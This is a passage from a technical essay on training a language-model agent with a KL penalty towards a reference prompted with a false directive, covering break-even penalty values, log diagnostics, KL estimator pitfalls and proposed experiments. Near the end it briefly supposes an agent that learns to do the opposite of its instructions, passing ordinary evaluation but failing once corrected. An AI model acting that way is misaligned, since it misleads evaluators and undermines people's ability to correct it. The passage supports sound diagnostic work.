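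A false instruction could affect the participants in several ways, and each predicts a different course of recovery. It could give the recommended symbol a high starting value, which ordinary learning would then correct. It could make people learn more from the symbol's successes and less from its failures. It could create a fixed choice bias, where people learn the correct values but add a constant bonus to the recommended symbol whenever they choose. Or this bonus could shrink as people become more certain of the symbol's value.

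The table applies these models to the database example, with the legacy database as the recommended option.

| Effect of the instruction | Condition for recovery | Database example |
|---|---|---|
| High starting value | Enough trials | A value of 1 falls below 0.5 after about 12 legacy queries |
| Distorted outcomes | Weak enough distortion | Recovery fails if the distortion factor exceeds about 3.1 |
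| Fixed choice bias | Bonus smaller than the reward gap | Recovery needs a bonus below 0.5 |
| Bonus that shrinks with certainty | Enough trials, if memory does not fade | About 20 legacy queries for a bonus of 2 standard deviations, 130 for 5 |

In the first row, each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1, and the new database starts at 0.5. In the last row, the learner leaves the legacy database once that database's estimated success rate plus the bonus drops below 50%. If the learner gradually forgets old results, so that only about 20 count, its certainty stops growing, and with a bonus much above 2 standard deviations it never leaves the legacy database.

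The second row needs more explanation. Suppose the learner multiplies its learning rate by b after a legacy success and divides it by b after a failure. Its estimate for a database that succeeds 30% of the time then settles, on average, at

0.3b² / (0.3b² + 0.7).

With no distortion (b = 1), the learner settles on a value of 0.3. This rises to 0.63 at b = 2, and at b = 3.1 it exceeds the new database's true value of 0.8. More trials only make the learner settle more firmly on the wrong value, as with a Bayesian learner that has a wrong likelihood.

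The fixed choice bias has the same form as the optimum of a KL-anchored policy. In the model used by Tardiff and colleagues, the log-odds of choosing the better option are

(Δ − ρ) / τ,

where ρ is the bonus and τ controls how random the choices are. The anchored policy's log-odds, −L + Δ/β, can be rewritten as (Δ − βL)/β. The two match if τ = β and ρ = βL. At β = 0.2, the outdated directive therefore acts like a person's bonus of 0.92 for the legacy database, and at β = 0.1 like a bonus of 0.46. A person with a fixed bias larger than the reward gap could know that the instruction is wrong and still follow it on most trials.

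Tardiff and colleagues found that the fixed choice bias best explained their participants' behaviour, but other work favours a bias in how people process outcomes. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) describes earlier computational and brain-imaging results as locating the effect of instructions there, and not in people's initial preferences or in the choice itself. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (2022) reports that the best-fitting model in earlier work amplified the effect of outcomes that agreed with the instruction and reduced the effect of those that did not.

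Part of the disagreement may come from the models researchers compared. The earlier choice-based model measured the recommended symbol against chance rather than against its partner, and Tardiff and colleagues introduced the fixed-bias version to correct this. A preference that lasts through 80 trials could also be either permanent or slow to fade. Withdrawing the instruction halfway through would help separate the explanations. Under a fixed choice bias, people should then switch to the better symbol almost at once, because they have already learned its value. If the instruction distorted their learning, the preference should persist after the instruction is withdrawn.

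Both effects may operate together. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) examines false cues about how painful or difficult a task will be. If a cue changes only how people perceive each experience, their expectations still reach the truth, but more slowly. If people also learn less from experiences that contradict the cue, their expectations may never reach the truth, and the cue's effect can even grow.

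People may also learn how far to trust an adviser. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (2024) separates a fixed tendency to follow a teacher's advice from a learned estimate of how rewarding it is to follow. Its model accounts for people's choices only when it includes both. A policy with a constant β has only the fixed tendency. Lowering β as confidence in the directive falls, as proposed earlier, would add something like the learned estimate.

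### Tests on language models trained with reward

The closest experiments with language models vary the strength or quality of the guidance without making it deliberately false. Yan and colleagues trained a small language model, Flan-T5, to complete text-based tasks, with a KL penalty towards a larger model's suggestions. A large penalty coefficient β made the trained policy follow the suggestions closely, a small one encouraged exploration, and the results were sensitive to the choice. The experiment shows that β matters, but it doesn't locate a break-even point for wrong guidance because the suggestions weren't deliberately wrong.

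Yan and colleagues also tested weaker sources of suggestions on household tasks, using a value function trained on the proposals of a 7-billion-parameter model. A 4-billion-parameter model acting alone completed none of the familiar tasks. When it proposed ten actions and the value function helped choose among them, it completed 46%. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 35% to 81% in the same comparison. Learned values can therefore compensate for a poor guide if the right action is among its proposals. With fifteen proposals instead of ten, success fell to 35% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the longer lists included actions the value function had not learned to evaluate.

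None of these studies uses reward to train a language model against a reference whose prompt contains a deliberately misleading directive, and none varies β and the amount of experience together under such a directive. The break-even rule therefore remains a mathematical prediction about the objective, without a direct experimental test in this setting. LINVIT's guarantee for poor priors is also a mathematical result that lacks such a test.

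The experiment would be simple to run. It would use a task with a known reward gap, a false directive in the reference's prompt, several values of β and several training lengths. The table gives the predicted probability of the new route in the database example when training uses mirror descent and starts from a copy of the prompted reference.

| β | After 10 time units | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
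| 0.05 | 34% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 11% | 11% |

If the rule is right, longer training should widen the differences between the rows. If the agent at β = 0.2 instead keeps improving until it prefers the new route, the training code is probably optimising something other than the reverse-KL objective with a fixed reference. Starting a second set of agents without the directive in their own prompts would show how much of any delay comes from rarely trying the new route.

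## Telling why a run has not recovered

The KL penalty is only one possible reason an agent still follows a seemingly wrong directive after long training. The agent may never have tried the right behaviour, the optimiser may be slow or favour a mediocre alternative, or the directive may be right. Figures without a named source are derived for the database example, where L is 4.6 nats, Δ is 0.5 and the break-even β is 0.109.

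| Cause | What the logs show | Change that tests it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directive is not wrong | The agent succeeds about as often on either route, or more often on the legacy one | Measure Δ again with forced queries | A clear gap in favour of the new route |
| The agent never tries the right behaviour | Almost no rewarded samples of it, and few groups that contain both routes | Force trials of the new route | Its share falls back once the forcing stops |
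| The penalty is too strong | Reward and KL level off, the new route earns rewards, and the log-odds settle near −L + Δ/β | Halve β | The log-odds do not rise |
| Optimisation is slow or collapsing | The log-odds are below −L + Δ/β and creeping up, or the new route's share falls while reward rises | Change the update rule, or reset the reference | The log-odds settle at the same value as before |

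### What the logs need to contain

Standard logs leave out the most useful figures. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, lists the average reward, its spread, the estimated KL divergence, the entropy of the model's predictions and the share of samples in groups where every sample earned the same reward. None of these is broken down by legacy and new queries. The engineer has to add the share of samples that take each route, the success rate on each route, and the agent's log-odds between the routes on a fixed set of requests.

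A low share of equal-reward groups can be falsely reassuring. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers GRPO for diffusion models, treats a share that stays above 50% as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty. That warning works for a mathematics problem that the agent almost never solves. But when the database agent starts training, only 5% of its groups of eight have equal rewards, even though 92% of the groups contain no query to the new database. The share of groups that contain both routes is the useful measure here.

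Some algorithms also hide the problem by filtering. Huang and colleagues' *ARMOR* describes how DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, which provide no reward signal. An engineer who counts such groups after the filter will find none, however many DAPO discarded.

The value of β also needs checking. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gave Hugging Face's default as 0.04, but according to the current documentation the default is 0 and the trainer logs the KL only when β is not zero. If the KL is missing from the logs, the run may have no penalty, in which case the directive in the reference's prompt has no effect on training.

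### Testing each cause

**Is the directive wrong?** The engineer takes a hundred requests, makes the agent query both databases for each one, and compares the success rates. The engineer can force a route by writing the opening of the query and letting the agent finish it. With a hundred queries per route, the standard error on the gap of 0.5 is about 0.06. Success rates from the training logs are less reliable because the agent chose the routes itself and may have sent the new database only the requests that suit it.

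A small measured gap does not always mean the directive is right. The agent may write poor queries to a database it has hardly used, so the engineer should also try some correct, hand-written ones. If those succeed, the agent needs practice with that database. The gap can also shrink during training. For example, if the agent learned to phrase legacy queries so that 70% of them succeeded, Δ would fall to 0.1 and the break-even coefficient to 0.022.

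**Has the agent tried the new database?** If the samples contain almost no queries to the new database, the engineer can add one successful example to each group of eight. The prompted reference is a poor source of these examples because its successes are mostly legacy queries.

Samples that the policy did not choose are usually weighted by their probability under the policy divided by their probability under the sampling scheme. For an agent that makes the query 1% of the time, a forced query's weight is 0.01/0.134, or 0.07. This weighting keeps the average update the same as without forcing, so the test would show little. To diagnose the cause, the engineer can instead give forced queries full weight until the new route reaches about half the probability, then stop forcing and watch. If a lack of trials was the cause, the route's probability keeps rising. At β = 0.2 it falls back towards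 11%, which points to the penalty.

**Is the penalty too strong?** A plateau in reward and KL is weak evidence that the penalty is too strong, because a learning rate that falls to zero also produces one. Hugging Face's trainer lowers the rate linearly by default. The value at which the log-odds settle is more informative. If the penalty is holding the run back, halving β should raise that value by Δ/β, or 2.5 nats at β = 0.2. The pull L cancels out of this difference, so an error in measuring it does not affect the test.

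**Is the optimiser the cause?** If β is well below break-even and the agent does try the new route, the remaining possible cause is the update itself. The engineer should track the new route's total share as well as its odds against the legacy route. In the earlier example with a partial copy of the new database, those odds improved even as the new route's share fell from 5% to 2.7%.

Resetting the reference helps in this case, but it also overcomes a penalty that is too strong, so recovery after a reset does not show which problem the run had. A better test keeps β and the reference fixed and changes only the update rule, for example to the regression method of Brantley and colleagues, which targets the same optimum. Switching to GRPO would be a poor test because it also changes the break-even coefficient.

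### A stuck run, step by step

Suppose an agent starts as a copy of the prompted reference and trains at β = 0.2 with plain policy gradient, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and 64 samples per step. An engineer smooths the logs over many steps and sees these values.

| Step | New-database share | Success rate | KL (nats) | Log-odds for the new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 31.8% | 0.02 | −3.3 |
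| 2,000 | 10% | 35.1% | 0.15 | −2.2 |
| 3,000 | 11% | 35.5% | 0.17 | −2.1 |

The cause is still unclear at step 1,000 because the log-odds are rising. A share of 11% is hard to interpret without the trend, because at β = 0.05 the agent would pass through 11% at about step 1,050 and reach even odds about 180 steps later.

By step 3,000 the log-odds have stopped at −2.1. Forced queries succeed 80% of the time on the new database and 30% on the legacy one, so the directive is wrong. The last hundred steps contain about 700 queries to the new database, so the agent has tried it. The predicted resting point is −4.6 + 0.5/0.2 = −2.1, which matches the observed value and suggests that the penalty is too strong.

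The engineer halves β to 0.1 and continues. The log-odds should rise towards +0.4, passing even odds after about 470 more steps. Because 0.1 is close to the break-even β, a small error in L could keep the agent just short of even odds. The engineer should therefore judge the diagnosis by whether the log-odds rise by 2.5 nats. No rise would refute it. A rise of only 1.1 nats would imply an effective reward gap of 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, perhaps because the code rescales rewards.

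Another check is to train a second agent that starts out taking the new route 90% of the time, using the original β = 0.2. If the penalty sets the outcome, this agent will also fall to 11%. If it stays near 90% while the first agent stays at 11%, the outcome depends on the starting point, and the problem lies in exploration or optimisation.

### When the code enforces a different penalty

These predictions assume that the code enforces the reverse-KL penalty. Trainers commonly estimate the KL in one of three ways. For a sampled response, k1 is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref), k2 is half its square, and k3 is π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref).

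Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that an estimate can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient when it goes into the loss. The divergence depends both on the log-ratio of each response and on how often the policy samples that response. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the log-ratio. (Tang and Munos, like Vojnovic and Yun, use "reverse" for the direction called forward here.)

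| Estimate and place | Penalty enforced on fresh samples | Break-even β for the database |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | 0.109 |
| k2 in the loss | reverse KL | 0.109 |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL | 0.255 |
| k1 in the loss | none, only noise | none |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | no stable optimum |

The last row is derived for a single choice. The two divergences nearly cancel close to the reference, leaving almost no anchor. Farther away, the negative term gives the policy an unbounded reward for moving away from what the reference does. This fits the results in *A Comedy of Estimators*, where every run with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and with four updates per batch, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at every coefficient tested.

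*A Comedy of Estimators* shows that putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient on fresh samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. It notes that k2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy. For that case, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* multiplies each k3 term by the current policy's probability divided by the older policy's.

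The choice of KL estimate does not always visibly affect the results. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics at β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. They suspect that the two directions of KL nearly coincide when a policy stays close to its reference. When they instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, training with k3 made little progress. An agent that overrides a strong directive has to move far from its reference, and the two directions then differ. When it sends 60% of its queries to the new database, its reverse KL is 2.1 nats and its forward KL is 0.9 nats.

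Tang and Munos add that, for long responses, penalising each token separately captures only part of the gradient, because an early token also affects the penalties on later ones. In their matching experiment, treating the whole response as one unit reduced the divergence faster. A token-level penalty could therefore make the twenty-step procedure deviate from the trajectory formula even if the estimate at each token is correct.

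The logged KL can also be misleading. Tang and Munos find that k3 is less noisy than k1 in small samples, and for the stuck agent, at 11% on the new database, the standard deviation per query is 0.46 nats for k3 and 0.78 for k1. But at 99%, it is 8.9 for k3 and 0.9 for k1. A single legacy query then gives a k3 value of 93, although the true divergence is 4.5. Sudden spikes in k3 may therefore mean that the agent has nearly recovered. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces such noise by averaging over the possible next tokens at each position instead of relying on the sampled token.

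A single batch can give a negative k1 by chance, but the true divergence is never negative, so an average below zero over many batches means something is wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports runs in which k1 fell sharply below zero while the gradient grew out of control, whereas k2 stayed stable. The mismatch between generation and training software mentioned earlier could also bias the average, and Hugging Face warns that this mismatch can destabilise training.

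Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, is another source of error because it makes a model give different probabilities for the same text. Before training, the engineer can compare the reference with an exact copy under the same prompt, and any divergence between them is measurement error.

### A controlled test of the threshold

The single-run checks all rely on the break-even rule. A factorial experiment could test that rule directly by crossing the type of directive with several values of L, β and training length. If the rule holds, the agent should come to prefer the new database, given enough experience, whenever βL/Δ is below 1, but no amount of experience should produce that preference when the ratio is above 1.

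The ratio also predicts the final log-odds, which are L · (Δ/(βL) − 1), so dividing each run's final log-odds by L should place all the runs on one curve. The table gives the predicted final share of the new database.

| βL/Δ | L = 2.2 (9 to 1) | L = 4.6 (99 to 1) | L = 6.9 (999 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 76% | 85% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 3% |

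The engineer can vary L by rewording the directive, from "the legacy database is usually best" to "always query the legacy database", and measure L each time. The engineer also needs to test at least two values of the reward gap Δ, because with only one, a dependence on βL/Δ would look the same as a dependence on βL alone.

Runs with a correct directive are best made by keeping the wording and swapping the two databases' success rates, so that L stays the same but the reward agrees with the directive. An agent that stops using the legacy database in these runs has a fault unrelated to bad guidance. Runs without a directive show how far reward can shift the model's default behavior. If they fail too, the directive is not the main obstacle.

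Three pulls and four coefficients give twelve combinations for wrong directives and twelve for correct ones, plus four without a directive. Running these 28 combinations with two reward gaps and five random seeds takes 280 runs. Testing different training lengths needs no extra runs if the learning rate is constant, because the engineer can save the agent at several points. If the threshold made no difference, the agent would recover in all five seeds below it and none of the five above it by chance once in 252 times. With three seeds, this would happen once in 20 times.

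Slow optimisation could hide the threshold. Even without a KL penalty, plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 needs over 10,000 steps to raise a probability from 0.1% to 50%. A second set of agents that starts at 50% would avoid this delay and show where each optimum lies.

If the results miss the predicted curve, the pattern of the misses suggests a cause:

- If L hardly matters and the threshold lies near β = Δ/2, the code is probably enforcing forward KL. Raising the pull from 99 to 1 to 999 to 1 moves that threshold only from 0.255 to 0.251.
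- If Δ does not matter either, GRPO's rescaling of rewards may be responsible. Vojnovic and Yun prove that with large groups and two answers whose rewards never vary, the final policy depends on β, the reference and which answer scores higher, but not on the size of the gap. The break-even β for a 99-to-1 pull is then about 1.02. (The database's rewards do vary, so the gap still counts there.)
- If agents recover at every β, the penalty probably has no effect on the gradient.

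The threshold can also be less sharp in a neural network, because the rule treats each request separately but the network uses the same weights for all of them. If the earlier directive has a pull of 2 nats on half the requests and 7.2 on the rest, then at β = 0.1 separate policies would use the new database 95% and 10% of the time, respectively. A network that could not tell the requests apart would use it 60% of the time on both halves. Training on each half alone would show whether shared weights are the cause.

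Sharing is more harmful if the directive is wrong for only a few requests. Suppose the records had moved for 5% of requests and the success rates were reversed for the others. For a policy that makes one choice for all requests, the average gap would be −0.45, so following the directive would still be correct. The rule would still predict recovery on the 5% at a low β, so the rule would appear to have failed when the actual cause was that the network couldn't tell those requests from the others.

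Noisy estimates make results vary between seeds, and larger batches reduce this variation. In tests with 100 possible actions, Tang and Munos found that agents trained with the correct gradient came closer to the optimum as the sample size grew, while those with k3 in the loss levelled off further from it. A departure that persists with larger batches is therefore more likely to come from the wrong penalty or from the network than from noise.

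### Removing or reversing the directive at test time

A recovered agent may have learned that the new database is better, or it may have learned only how to respond to one prompt. The engineer can find out which by changing the agent's own prompt after training, without further updates. Changing the reference's prompt would have no effect, since the trained agent no longer uses the reference.

The table shows how often an agent that read the old directive during training would choose the new database under each of three prompts. The unprompted rate is how often the original model chooses the new database without any directive.

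| What the agent learned | Old directive | No directive | "Always query the new database" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new database is better | high | high | high |
| To disregard this particular directive | high | near the unprompted rate | high |
| To do the opposite of such directives | high | near the unprompted rate | low |
| Nothing that overrides the directive | low | near the unprompted rate | high |

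If the unprompted rate is already high, the engineer cannot use the "No directive" column to distinguish general learning from a response to the prompt. The engineer then needs requests for which the original model prefers the legacy database without being told to.

An agent that does the opposite of its instructions would pass an ordinary evaluation but fail once someone corrected the directive. The engineer should also test unrelated instructions, such as one about answer format, because training against a false directive may have made the agent less likely to follow sound ones. Rewording the old directive would show whether the agent responds to its meaning or only to its exact wording.

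If the directive was given only to the reference during training, the engineer reverses the test by adding the directive to the agent's prompt. If the agent then goes back to using the legacy database, its recovery holds only while the directive is left out of the prompt.

The check also helps with a stuck run. Suppose the original model chose the legacy database 40% of the time without a directive, and the trained agent, which never read one, now chooses it 89% of the time. The penalty has moved the preference into the agent's weights, so editing the agent's prompt will not remove it. If the agent instead read the directive throughout training and returns to 40% without it, the preference still depends on the prompt, and deleting the directive from the agent's prompt restores the original behaviour without retraining.
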